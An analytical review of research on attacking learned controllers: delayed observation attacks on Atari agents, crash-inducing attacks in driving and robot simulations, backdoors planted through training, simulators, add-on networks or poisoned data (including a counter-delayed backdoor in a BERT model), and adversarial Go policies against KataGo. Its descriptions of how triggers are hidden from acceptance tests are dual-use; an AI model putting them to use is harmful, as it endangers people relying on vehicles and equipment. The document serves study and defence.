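| Pong | Rainbow | PGD | 62% | 6–28% | 14% |
| Pong | Rainbow | FGSM | 57% | 10–26% | 16% |
| Space Invaders | A2C | PGD | 70% | 79–89% | 84% |
| Space Invaders | A2C | FGSM | 89% | 77–83% | 79% |
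| Space Invaders | Rainbow | PGD | 93% | 48–89% | 74% |
| Space Invaders | Rainbow | FGSM | 57% | 4–16% | 9% |

The highest success rate for a delayed attack was 89%, reached twice in Space Invaders, once with Rainbow at a delay of one step and once with A2C at a delay of seven steps. The paper also reports success rates "as high as 93%", but that figure is for an immediate change.

Rainbow usually resisted the delayed attack. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to its greater complexity, but that does not explain the Space Invaders results, where PGD changed Rainbow's later actions 74% of the time on average and FGSM only 9%. The published table has no margins of error, so it is also hard to explain why PGD's success against Rainbow fell from 79% at two steps to 48% at three and was back at 78% by five. Success was above 70% for every agent and game only when ε was larger than 0.7.

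The delays were short. Atari agents usually choose a new action every four frames, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so nine steps take 0.6 seconds. A five-second delay, as in the fuel truck crash that Zhao and colleagues imagined, would take 75 steps at the same rate.

### Would random noise have done as well?

In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues also tested a more ordinary attack, which altered images throughout the game to lower the agent's score. Their crafted alterations did not do significantly better than random noise of the same overall size. They concluded that researchers should always include random noise as a baseline. This is good advice, because an attacker gains nothing from predicting the agent's behavior if random noise does the same damage.

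They also criticised earlier researchers for leaving this comparison out, which was not entirely fair, because Kos and Song (2017) had made it two years before in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*. They found that noise of up to 0.02 had little effect on their agent, while noise of 0.05 or more severely damaged its play. FGSM succeeded at much lower levels, and they called it "orders of magnitude more effective than random noise".

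*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* later found an equally clear difference. This 2021 paper attacked A2C agents with a very small budget:

| Game | ε | Score with no attack | Score with random noise | Scores under crafted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.008 | 21 | 21 | −21 to −20.8 |
| Q*bert | 0.006 | 13,564 | 14,394 | 47 to 437 |
| Beam Rider | 0.014 | 15,222 | 14,939 | 208 to 586 |

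In Pong, where scores range from −21 (total defeat) to 21 (a perfect win), the agent still scored 21 under noise, but the crafted attacks reduced its score to −21.

The disagreement most likely comes from differences in the attackers' access to the victim's network. An attacker who can calculate alterations from the network itself aims much better than one who relies on a rough copy. The attack budget also matters, because strong enough noise does plenty of damage by itself. Zhao and colleagues' finding therefore applies to attackers who know little about their target, and a 2026 experiment with robot controllers, described below, shows that it has exceptions even there. The 2019 preprint had extended the criticism to earlier researchers' results. The published version mostly limits it to black-box attacks, although its conclusion still describes the missing baseline as a serious fault in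 previous work.

The time-bomb experiment has no random-noise baseline to compare with FGSM and PGD, even though the paper's conclusion presents delayed misbehaviour as the one advantage that crafted alterations have over noise. The closest evidence is a chart, included in the preprint but not in the published version, which shows that FGSM and PGD changed more of an agent's actions than noise of the same size. That test measured immediate actions and used Cartpole, which was not in the time-bomb experiment.

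Noise might have been effective in the delayed test. The budget of 0.3 was six times the noise level that severely damaged play in Kos and Song's experiments, although they added noise to every frame and the time-bomb attack altered only one. If noise on a single frame changes the agent's next move, the rest of the game may go differently without further interference.

### What a changed action proves

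Suppose the altered image does nothing except push the game onto a different path. The agent's later actions will still often differ from the original ones, simply because it is responding to different situations. Pong gives a sense of how often. According to Tretschk and colleagues, the agent chooses among six actions. If it used all six equally often, its actions on two unrelated paths would differ 5/6 of the time, or 83%. If it chose one action half the time and each of the others 10% of the time, they would differ

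1 − (0.5² + 5 × 0.1²) = 70%

of the time. The A2C agent in Pong changed its later action in 50% to 76% of attempts, which is no more than unrelated paths could produce. The success rates for A2C also hardly changed between one step and nine. If the attacker were really aiming at a particular step, success should become harder with distance. Neither point proves that the predictor was useless, but the experiment cannot distinguish an aimed attack from a lucky push.

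The experiment also counted any change of action as a success. An attacker who wants a truck to hit a wall needs it to steer towards the wall, and a slightly different throttle setting would not achieve that. Zhao and colleagues doubted that a black-box attacker could choose the right harmful action without having seen the agent take it. In Pong, the paddle only moves up and down, so several of the six actions must do the same thing. Some of the changes counted as successes may therefore have had no effect.

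The paper reports the somewhat surprising result that changing an agent's actions and putting it on a different path often made little difference to its score. Under continuous interference, Pong agents failed at about a fifth of the distortion that Space Invaders agents did, but their actions were harder to change after a delay than those of Space Invaders agents. The number of changed actions is therefore a poor guide to the harm an attack would do.

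The size of the alteration also makes the result less worrying. The success rates above come from attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, or about 77 shades on the usual scale of 256 shades of grey. Anyone looking at such an image would see that something was wrong with it, though a controller may have nobody watching its camera feed. Zhao and colleagues also show a Pong image whose alteration a person would not notice, in which no pixel changed by more than 0.01, or about 3 shades. The published paper reports that this image triggered a later action, so small alterations can sometimes work, but it gives no success rate for them.

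A more convincing experiment would replay the same game from the same starting point once without interference, once with a crafted alteration and once with random noise of the same size. It would record the timing of any harm, such as a lost life or a crash. If the crafted alteration caused more harm at the intended step than at the steps around it, and the noise did not, the experiment would show that the attacker could control that timing.

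The original result still shows that one false observation can affect what a learned agent does several steps later, and that an attacker may be able to cause this without knowing how the agent works. This is not very surprising, given the ways an effect can last in a closed loop, but nobody had tested it on agents of this kind. Like most work of its time, the experiment used only games, with no real or simulated vehicles, robots or industrial equipment.

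### What changed between preprint and publication

The paper appeared in 2020 at a workshop of a conference on dependable computer systems, and Cambridge's record of the accepted version marks it as peer-reviewed. The published version keeps the preprint's method and main conclusions but gives the time-bomb results in a table instead of charts, which makes it much easier to see how much they vary.

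It also omits two passages that matter for safety. One is a remark that, in practice, very few attacks on neural networks are a real threat to deployed systems. The other is the preprint's closing question. If reinforcement learning is to control safety-critical equipment, the authors wrote, people will need a way to ensure that adversaries cannot find and exploit such traps. They did not propose one and left the problem to other researchers.

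This is a question about assurance, meaning justified confidence in a system before it goes into use. An operator would need good reason to believe that no exploitable trap exists, including traps nobody has thought of, so a way to spot altered images would not be enough. One successful attack in a game provides little evidence about how to establish this.

### Shorter attacks and simulated crashes

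Later researchers have mostly tried to do more damage with less interference or less knowledge. In *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Krish and Rahmati (2025) criticised attacks at scattered moments, such as those of Lin and colleagues, because a real attacker may not be able to interfere at will. They allowed their attacker only a few consecutive steps. This limit is realistic for someone who can reach a sensor only briefly, such as a person at the roadside as a car passes. In simulated robots, these brief attacks drastically reduced performance and worked as well as attacks spread over the same task. Krish and Rahmati measured how much performance fell, but did not try to cause a failure at a chosen later time.

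*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that takes account of longer periods. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to choose each alteration based on the last 5, 10 and 20 steps. In the game Breakout, an agent that normally scored 427 points scored 7 under this attack and 41 under FGSM. When the attacker had to work from a substitute agent, the scores were 20 under this attack and 130 under FGSM.

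The attack interferes at every step, using past steps to make each new alteration more effective, and aims only to lower the total score. The word "temporal" in the title could therefore mislead readers into expecting delayed harm. One observation from a simulated football game resembles a trap. Simpler attacks usually made the player lose the ball, while this one tended to make the player pass it to an opponent, which gave the other team a chance to score later. The attacker did not, however, choose when the goal would come.

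Experiments with simulated driving come closer to measuring physical harm because they count collisions. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, trains an attacker to cause unsafe actions over several steps, ending in a failure such as a crash. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, give more detailed results for an attack that uses no fabricated data. Their attacker replaces either the camera image or the car's speed and route data with a genuine reading from ten steps earlier, so that the two no longer match. The attacker can see what the driving policy does but not how it works, and it learns when to interfere and which data to replace.

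The experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, with dense traffic. The table shows how often one driving policy, trained with PPO, a common training method, collided.

| Condition | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| No attack | 6.8% |
| Old data from one source, at random times | 4.0% |
| Old data from both sources, at random times | 12.0% |
| Altered data, at learned times | 16.8% |
| Old data from one source, at learned times | 35.6% |

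Old data sent at random times did little harm, so most of the effect came from choosing the right moment and source. Results varied between policies. A policy designed to resist false observations crashed in 18.6% of runs under this attack and in 32.2% under the altered-data attack. The crash rate of a policy built on a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, rose from 2% to 62%.

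The delay in this experiment is in the sensor data, not necessarily in the harm. The attacker could interfere up to 30 times in a run of at most 50 steps, and did so about 24 times on average against the PPO policy. During training, Xiong and Chang rewarded the attacker for any collision within a set period after an attack, so a crash one step later counted as much as one near the end of that period. They did not report how long after the last interference the crashes happened, which would have shown whether any resembled a trap.

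In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked controllers trained to respect safety limits as well as to complete a task, and did so not only in simulation. Their attacker has 20 recordings of the controller behaving safely and a similar environment to practise in, but never sees the controller's internals or tests inputs on it beforehand. The attacker uses the recordings to estimate which situations the controller avoids, then looks for changes to the controller's observations that should lead it into those situations.

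The experiments covered five simulated tasks with three budgets each. In 12 of the 15 cases, the attack caused more safety violations than any other method with the same access, including random noise. This is the exception to the noise finding above. An attacker who cannot see the controller's internals can do better than noise, at least when the attack is designed to cause safety violations and the attacker can practise. In seven of the 12 cases, the attack also did better than attacks that used the controller's internal estimates of reward and safety.

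Fan and colleagues also ran the attack on a physical mobile robot, so attacks on learned controllers have now been tested outside games and simulators. But they altered the robot's observations at every control step, which makes this another case of continuous steering. No study published since 2019 appears to have altered a controller's observations, stopped, and then measured physical harm at a time the attacker chose in advance.

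## Can a trap be built into a controller before delivery?

In simulation and on a few small robots, researchers have produced controllers that work normally until a trigger appears and then do what an attacker wants. To plant such a backdoor, the attacker needs access to something used to build or deliver the controller, such as the training software, the simulator, the tuning data or the finished file.

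### Two aims at once

A backdoored policy has to earn a normal return when the trigger is absent and take the attacker's chosen action when it is present. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, write these aims as two errors that the attacker tries to minimise, averaged over all states s:

stealth error = |V⁺(s) − V(s)|

attack error = 1 − π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))

V⁺(s) is the backdoored policy's expected return from state s, and V(s) is the expected return of an honestly trained policy from the same state. δ(s) is state s with the trigger added, and π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) is the probability that the backdoored policy then takes the attacker's action, a⁺. For a continuous command, such as a speed, the attack error is the distance between the command and a⁺.

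The two aims rarely conflict, because they concern different observations. Suppose an attacker wants the water-rig controller to open its valve whenever a flow sensor shows a particular unusual pattern. At the target level the rig receives a reward of 3 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.95, leaving the valve alone has a long-term value of 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60. Opening the valve disturbs the level for a while and has a lower value, say 57. If the attacker adds a bonus of 5 for opening the valve when the pattern is present, the value of opening it rises to 62, and the policy learns to do so. Any bonus above 3, the gap between the two original values, would be enough. When the pattern is absent, the reward is unaltered and the policy learns to hold the level.

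An attacker who cannot change the reward can change the *transitions*, meaning what happens after each action. If every action except a⁺ leads to bad results when the trigger is present, a policy trained with the owner's own reward formula will learn to choose a⁺.

An ordinary acceptance test measures the normal return, which the attacker deliberately preserves. If the trigger appears by chance in one run in a million, 1,000 test runs have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Testers would need a method that searches for hidden triggers.

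### Control of the training process

In the early attacks, the attacker could tamper with the training process. TrojDRL, which Panagiota Kiourti and colleagues published in 2020, changes some of the agent's observations and rewards during training and, in a stronger version, its actions too. The trigger is a small patch of pixels in the corner of a game image. The attack succeeded with as little as 0.025% of the training data altered.

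SleeperNets, an attack that Ethan Rathbun and two co-authors published in 2024, selects the steps to alter only once a stretch of play has finished. It made agents in four Atari games take the attacker's chosen action every time the trigger appeared. However, it needs access to the training data in the victim's computer, which would often require installing malware. An intruder with that much access could do plenty of other damage, so researchers have since studied how little access is enough.

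### Control of the simulator alone

Rathbun and colleagues assume an attacker who writes and releases a simulator that other people then use for training. The attacker doesn't know what task they will train for and can neither see nor change the reward, which many developers calculate outside the simulator. The attack, called Daze, works like this:

1. At a small fraction of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation it returns.
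2. If the agent responds with the attacker's action, the simulator ignores that action and returns the normal observation, so the agent loses nothing.
3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its commands with random ones for several steps. It also marks those observations, so the agent can learn to connect them with poor results.

Random commands usually do badly at tasks that require training, so the agent learns to avoid them by taking the attacker's action. Rathbun and colleagues proved that, if random behaviour is never the best choice, any policy that is optimal in the doctored simulator always takes the attacker's action when the trigger appears and is also optimal in an unmodified simulator. In practice, training seldom finds an optimal policy, so they also tested the attack.

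| Simulated task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Normal return, honest simulator | Normal return, Daze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,736 | 1,628 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,085 | 2,322 |
| Reacher (moving an arm) | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.4 | −5.1 |
| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 238 | 227 |
| Waiter (robot carrying a ball) | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 441 | 393 |

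The percentages measure how often the policy's command came close to the attacker's when the trigger was present. The largest loss of normal return, 11% in the Waiter task, is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so a developer would have little reason to suspect anything. The comparison puts the older attacks at some disadvantage, because they were designed for games with a few separate actions and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them. In four Atari games, Daze succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time, about as often as SleeperNets.

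The researchers then moved the Intersection and Waiter policies to physical robots with depth cameras. When the trigger was in view, one robot accelerated into another at a crossing, and a robot carrying a ball turned sharply, crashed and dropped it. Rathbun and colleagues believe these were the first reinforcement-learning backdoors to work on real hardware. They show the crashes and the speeds recorded in two runs, but all the percentages in the table come from simulation.

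Daze would be hard to notice during training. Developers often vary a simulator's behaviour at random so that policies will cope with real conditions, and an attacker could hide the random commands among those variations. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code engineers can read, although they warn that reading it may not reveal the attack.

### Control of a finished policy or component

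An attacker may not need to influence training at all. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes backdoors that an attacker plants through a single component or adds after training. Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, give a simple example of a late addition. They leave the original controller unchanged and install a second, smaller network beside it. The second network reads the robot's position, heading and destination and outputs one number, m, which multiplies the speed commands for both wheels:

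new wheel speed = m × original wheel speed

Normally m is 1, which has no effect. In a simulation of a robot that checks stock in a shop, m changed when the robot entered a 20 cm square around its charging station. In one version, m fell to about 0 and the robot stopped roughly 9 cm short of the charging point. In the other, m rose to 10 and the robot suddenly sped up. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the added network has about 4,600 adjustable numbers and the main controller about 100,000.

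The attack was less well hidden than Younesi and colleagues suggest. The robot must enter the trigger square every time it recharges, so an acceptance test that included one recharge would have exposed the attack. The researchers propose narrower triggers, such as arriving from a particular direction, but did not test one. In the version with sudden acceleration, m was also wrong by about 0.3 on average outside the square, probably because of large errors near its edge.

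The main controller in this experiment was a neural network trained to copy a classical controller, without reinforcement learning. The method would work on any controller that outputs speeds, if the attacker can alter the software package or an update. That attacker could do the same thing with a few lines of ordinary code. Younesi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a network is harder to spot in a code review.

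### Which triggers delay the harm?

A backdoor's dormant period ends when the trigger appears, but the harm may still come later. Most published backdoors act immediately.

| Trigger | Who or what presents it | When the misbehaviour starts |
|---|---|---|
| Mark added to an image | An attacker who can alter sensor data | At once |
| Printed patch on the floor | Anyone who can reach the robot's route | At once |
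| Location | The robot's ordinary work | At once |
| Series of an opponent's moves | Another agent in the same environment | After the series, and it continues once the series has ended |
| Earlier event that the policy remembers | Anyone who can arrange the event | At a later decision |

A physical trigger is more practical than an altered image because the attacker doesn't have to break into the sensor data, but it is also less reliable. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye et al., 2026) tested backdoors on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. A patch on the floor changes the camera image but not the scanner's readings, which vary from run to run. Three older attacks, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets, made the robot do what the attacker wanted in only 21% to 57% of trials. SleeperNets had the lowest success rate, although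 it never failed in the Atari games.

Huang, Ye and colleagues improved on this by training the policy to respond to a family of similar patches, under varied lighting and viewing angles. Their attack worked in 83.5% of trials, but in only 43.4% when they replaced the family with a single fixed design. Without the patch, the robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a policy with no trap built in.

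A trial counted as a success if the robot turned, stopped or drove straight on as the attacker intended. Not every success caused a collision, but in some trials the robot drove into an obstacle that its laser scanner was reporting correctly. The paper describes an attacker who can alter only a small part of the training data, but the published method also adds training steps, so the attacker would need to control the training process.

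*BACKDOORL* comes closer to delayed harm. Its attacker trains one policy to win a competitive game and another to lose, then combines them in a single network that switches from winning to losing after the opponent makes a particular series of moves. The losing behaviour continues after those moves end, but, as with the 2019 backdoors in sequential models described earlier, only while the network's memory retains the trigger.

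A counter removes that limit. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) added one to BERT, a language model that they had trained to classify short texts. The module counts the texts that contain two of four trigger words. For roughly the first 500 of these, it makes the model ignore the trigger words and classify the text normally. After that, it makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the words appear.

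This version produced the attacker's answer in 98.7% to 100% of cases after the threshold and almost never before it, with a few early activations between 400 and 500. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than one percentage point on all four datasets. Someone who discovered the trigger words and tried them 100 times would conclude they were harmless.

This is the clearest published example of a trigger separated from its effect, but Ding and colleagues did not test it on a controller. The attacker must also be able to change the model's structure, and by default the count returns to zero when the software reloads the model. The count might therefore never reach the threshold in a car that restarts every morning, but it would have much more time to do so in a plant controller that runs for months between shutdowns.

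### Backdoors in "safe" reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent to meet safety requirements as well as perform a task. A requirement may be a formal rule, such as "always stay more than a certain distance from a hazard", or a second score, called a *cost*, that must stay below a limit. This protects against an agent that takes risks to earn more reward, but it depends on training signals that nobody has tampered with.

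Jiang, Liu and Kong, in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, corrupted those signals in four simulated tasks in which a small robot had to avoid hazards. They tested two kinds of trigger. An active trigger is a false reading that the attacker sends to an acceleration sensor. A passive trigger is the robot coming close to a hazard, which requires no further action from the attacker.

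With a passive trigger, the attacker penalises the robot during training for entering the zone around a hazard, but rewards it for moving towards the hazard once inside. The resulting policy appears cautious while the robot is outside the zone.

With up to 2% of training steps altered, the robot broke the safety rule in these shares of runs:

| Task | Passive trigger | Active trigger | Active backdoor, no trigger |
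|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 51.4% | 60.0% | 13.0% |
| Circle between walls | 36.8% | 49.6% | 10.6% |
| Push a box | 99.4% | 97.8% | 26.8% |
| Touch the right button | 90.4% | 90.2% | 30.0% |

These results are for an attacker who could also choose the robot's actions during training. Attacks that changed only the reward, or the reward and the observations, usually did worse.

The last column weakens the claim of stealth, because a robot that breaks its safety rule in 10% to 30% of ordinary runs would fail most acceptance tests. Jiang and colleagues don't give the violation rate of a policy without the backdoor, so the backdoor may not cause all of these failures. Their mathematical guarantee also may not cover the experiments. With the discount factor they used, it requires a penalty more than 99 times as large as the worst safety score near a hazard. They set the penalty at 50, which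 is enough only if that score never falls below about −0.5.

Violations came after an average of about 50 to 700 steps, depending on the task and the attack. These intervals measure how quickly the attack works, not a delay the attacker chose.

In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) assumed the victim had outsourced the training or downloaded a finished policy. Their trigger was five vases standing in a cross, which anyone could set up without touching the controller. The attacker starts with two policies, one trained to respect the safety limit and one trained only for reward. The backdoored policy learns to imitate the reward-only policy when the vases form the cross and the safe policy otherwise.

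The backdoored policy met the paper's tests for both effectiveness and stealth in 40 of 45 combinations of robot, training method and frequency of the trigger during training. In one combination, placing the vases raised the average cost from 22.9, which was under the limit of 25, to 55.2. The average reward also rose, from 21.0 to 24.3, because the robot took a shorter route through the hazards, so an operator who watched only task performance would have seen an improvement. The same arrangement had little effect on policies without the backdoor, so the extra violations came from the backdoor.

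Individual runs varied widely, and some of the "safe" policies exceeded the limit on average even without an attack. Harm from a backdoor would be somewhat harder to notice in such a policy.

### A backdoor in a classical controller

Controllers without neural networks can also contain backdoors. *BADControl*, a paper by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, demonstrates this in two classical designs, the PID controller and the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). An LQR multiplies the differences between its measurements and their targets by fixed numbers, called gains, that balance accuracy against control effort. Engineers increasingly calculate such gains from recorded data, and the attacker alters those records, for example by compromising data loggers in test vehicles or an outside data supplier.

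The attack exploits the way a control loop responds to oscillation. Every loop amplifies some rhythms and damps others, much as a swing responds most to pushes that match its own rhythm. Engineers describe the worst case with one number, the H∞ norm:

‖G‖∞ = maximum of |G(ω)| over all frequencies ω

|G(ω)| is the size of the resulting oscillation divided by the size of the disturbance that causes it, at frequency ω. The attacker looks for small changes to the records that make this maximum as large as possible once the engineers have calculated the gains. Three conditions keep the result inconspicuous: no data point may change by more than a set amount, only part of the data may change, and the loop must remain stable. In one lane-keeping test, changing 10% of the data points by no more than a thousandth of the largest recorded value raised the peak amplification from 1 to 2.5.

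Rhythmic driving activates the backdoor in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In the simulation, an ordinary car drives between the attacker and the victim. The attacker speeds up and slows down at the chosen frequency, the middle car copies this, and the victim responds more and more strongly until it hits the middle car. The attacker can then drive away. In one example, the gap grew, then closed rapidly, and the crash came more than 12 seconds after the attacker first braked. The attacker was still manoeuvring, so the harm built up during the trigger rather than following it after a pause.

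| Attacker's maximum acceleration | PID with backdoor | LQR with backdoor | Either without backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3 m/s² | 33% crashed | 78% crashed | 0% crashed |
| 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 100% crashed | 100% crashed | 0% crashed |

The 100% figure therefore depends on repeated hard acceleration and braking, which other drivers would notice. But the attacker doesn't have to perform the manoeuvre perfectly, since moderate random errors did not reduce the number of crashes and about 60% of the crashes still happened with larger errors. Tests with small physical robots gave similar results. The clean robot never crashed, while the backdoored one crashed in half of the trials when the attacker changed speed by 0.25 m/s and in every trial when the change was 0.5 m/s or more.

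In the lane-keeping test, evenly spaced patches on the road misled the camera and caused the oscillation. The car with a poisoned PID controller crossed the line by 62% of its own width, and the car with a poisoned LQR controller crossed it by 43%. The 0% figure for clean controllers has limited value as a comparison, because Burbano and colleagues chose a disturbance just strong enough for a clean car to touch the line.

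The backdoor was also tested against Acero, an existing falsification tool that searches automatically for manoeuvres that make a vehicle unsafe. In 30 runs on each controller, lasting more than 15 hours per controller, Acero found one crash with the poisoned PID controller and none with the LQR. Its search selects whatever brings a collision closer at each step, but this attack has to let the gap widen first. That is a weakness in the search strategy, and a different test might do much better. Engineers can measure how a control loop responds across a range of frequencies, and a tall, unexpected peak would be a warning.

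Burbano and colleagues propose two defences, both of which apply while engineers are calculating the gains. One is *regularisation*, which penalises large values in the calculation. The table shows the peak amplification with the best penalty they tried:

| Poisoned controller | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
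| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The penalty did not help the LQR in cruise control, because that design applies it to an intermediate quantity and not to the gains. In a PID controller the penalty does limit the gains, but a very heavy penalty pushes them to zero, so the controller does nothing.

The other defence, for LQR, assumes from the start that someone has tampered with the data:

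choose K to minimise the normal cost, subject to ‖G‖∞ ≤ γ for every data set within ε of the one received

K is the table of gains, and γ is the highest amplification that the engineers will accept. There are infinitely many such data sets, but a theorem from control theory reduces them to a single condition that a computer can check. The defence guarantees that amplification stays within γ if the tampering is no larger than ε and a linear model describes the vehicle well enough. Engineers have to guess ε, since they don't know what an attacker did.

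### What reinforcement learning adds

*BADControl* shows that the basic weakness is the use of untrusted data. Anyone who calculates a controller's settings from records that an attacker can alter may install a hidden flaw, even in one with only three adjustable numbers. Checking where the records came from is therefore as relevant to a PID loop as to a neural network.

Reinforcement learning gives the attacker more places to interfere, because the reward and the simulator also shape the trained controller. A neural network also allows a wider range of hidden behaviour, because it can connect almost any pattern it can recognise, such as a patch on the floor or an arrangement of vases, to an unrelated command. If the network has memory, it can issue the command after the pattern has disappeared. Poisoned gains can only exaggerate a response that the controller already has, so the attacker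 has to keep pushing the system at the right frequency.

The readable designs mentioned earlier, in which reinforcement learning tunes a PID controller, remove most of that freedom. Engineers can calculate the finished loop's frequency response from its gains and a model of the equipment, whereas they cannot list every pattern a network might recognise. But the gains still come from a reward and a simulator, so an attacker who controlled either could try to produce the same kind of hidden amplification.

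## Do defeats of game-playing AI tell us anything about vehicles and plants?

Much of the research on misleading learned controllers uses games, as the Atari time-bomb experiment did. Anyone who applies it to equipment has to accept four premises:

1. An opponent can lead even a highly skilled game-playing agent into failure.
2. The agent fails because of the way it learned.
3. Equipment controllers learn in similar ways.
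4. An attacker can influence equipment about as much as an opponent can influence a game.

If all four claims are true, attackers can probably lead equipment controllers into failure too. The evidence about skilled game agents is very strong. The rest of the argument works fairly well for some robots and vehicles, but poorly for chemical plants.

### Opponents trained to beat one victim

The earliest attacks altered what the agent saw. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues changed each pixel of an Atari image by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which in many cases cut the agent's score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image cannot store such a small change, so an attacker would have to make it in software after the camera captures the image. The researchers suggested that paint on a road might have a similar effect on a car, but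 did not test this.

An attacker can rarely edit another system's camera image pixel by pixel. Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that other drivers can affect what a car's camera sees, but they can't make a building disappear. An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to make one particular victim fail by acting in their shared environment, so it doesn't need to alter the victim's sensors.

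In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this idea on simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by *self-play*, training against earlier versions of its opponent as both sides improved. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up, by lying on the ground in positions that made the runner's policy choose bad actions. It trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner.

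To check the explanation, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, although it lost more often to a normal blocker. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Adversarial policies were less effective in a sumo game, where they did worse than normal opponents against two of the three victims.

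These humanoids were much less skilled than people, so they may have lost simply because they were poor players. Go is a better test because the best programs play far better than any human.

### A trap on the Go board

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They had grey-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Their adversary started with no knowledge of Go and learned by playing against KataGo, beginning with weaker versions.

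The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another adversary against the protected program, and this one found the *cyclic attack*.

The attack builds up over many moves. The adversary first gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring while KataGo's network wrongly rates it as safe and KataGo plays elsewhere. A human amateur would see the danger and save the stones. When the adversary fills the last empty point, it captures the whole ring at once, and KataGo cannot recover.

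For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swung between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat before settling. If an operator relied on a controller's confidence as a warning, a failure like this could leave no time to act.

The cyclic attack is a trap in the sense used here, because ordinary-looking changes to the surroundings cause a sudden loss much later. Unlike in a time-bomb attack, the adversary keeps playing until the capture and can adjust its plan after every reply.

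KataGo chooses moves by searching possible continuations, so the researchers also tested whether more searching would protect it:

| Positions searched per move | Games played | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More searching clearly helps, but it is not a practical defence, because searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from just under 60% to a little over 80%.

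The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness. Finding the attack took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, but a Go expert on the research team learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

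### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix the weakness by training new adversaries against each defended program.

KataGo's developer had already tried training it on examples of the attack. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, started from cyclic positions. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But a new adversary soon beat it with a different method, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The developer added examples of this too, and another adversary won with a larger ring.

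The researchers then ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program learned to beat that adversary. For the last defence, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas and might therefore fail to recognise a large ring.

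| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defended program | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, same adversary as above | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

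The adversary that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat, and the one that won 91% needed about 6%. All the attacks in the table except the one with the two-stone gift used rings of some kind. A human would find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the program did not reliably apply what it had learned about one ring to the next.

The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. The drop from 81% to 4% shows that an attack can depend heavily on how much the defended program searches. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks used 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so a faster way to find attacks might also produce a much better defence.

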